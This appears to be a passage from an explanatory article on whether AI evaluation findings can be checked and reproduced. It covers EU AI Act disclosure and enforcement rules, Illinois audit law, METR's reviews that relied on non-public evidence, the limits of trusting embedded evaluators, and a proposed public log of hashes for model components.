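The European Union's AI Act requires developers to share some of this information, mostly with regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and computing power, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Officials who receive it must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build a model into their own products are entitled to a shorter set of documents. The public gets a summary of the training data, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

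Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. It can do this when the documents aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a serious EU-level risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A research team with an unexplained 3-point gap can't use any of these powers, and the Commission could leave a finding about a model's architecture unpublished.

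Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under a law signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first of its kind in a US state. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. A clear advantage of legally required audits over the current pilots is that companies can't decline to renew them.

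### Is a finding reproduced if only an approved evaluator can check it?

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some information private. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and report reasoned conclusions about it, so the public can learn more than it would if developers had to either publish everything or say nothing.

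In earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR used evidence that isn't public. For its 2025 pilot review, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version leaves out. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

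Investors similarly rely on auditors to check company accounts and never see the underlying records. But financial auditors follow detailed common standards and can face penalties for careless work. Embedded evaluators have no agreed standards yet, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Trust in embedded evaluators' reports therefore has to rest mainly on each evaluator's reputation.

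An audit also differs from a reproduction, which requires a second group to get the same result independently. If METR reports that a model behaves in a certain way during training, the developer could have another group try to reproduce the result without publishing anything, by giving that group the same access and letting it work without seeing METR's conclusions. Having several organisations in each company, as the open letter calls for, would make this possible if some of them examined the same question. But OpenAI has given its four assessors largely different tasks.

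The argument for secrecy is also much weaker for some details, such as file hashes, from which a rival would learn almost nothing. Developers could publish a dated log with separate hashes for the weights, hidden prompt, filters and serving software, adding an entry whenever one of them changed. The two teams in the example could then find out which parts of the service, if any, had changed during the three months between their tests. Outsiders would have to trust the log unless an embedded evaluator or an enclave confirmed it.
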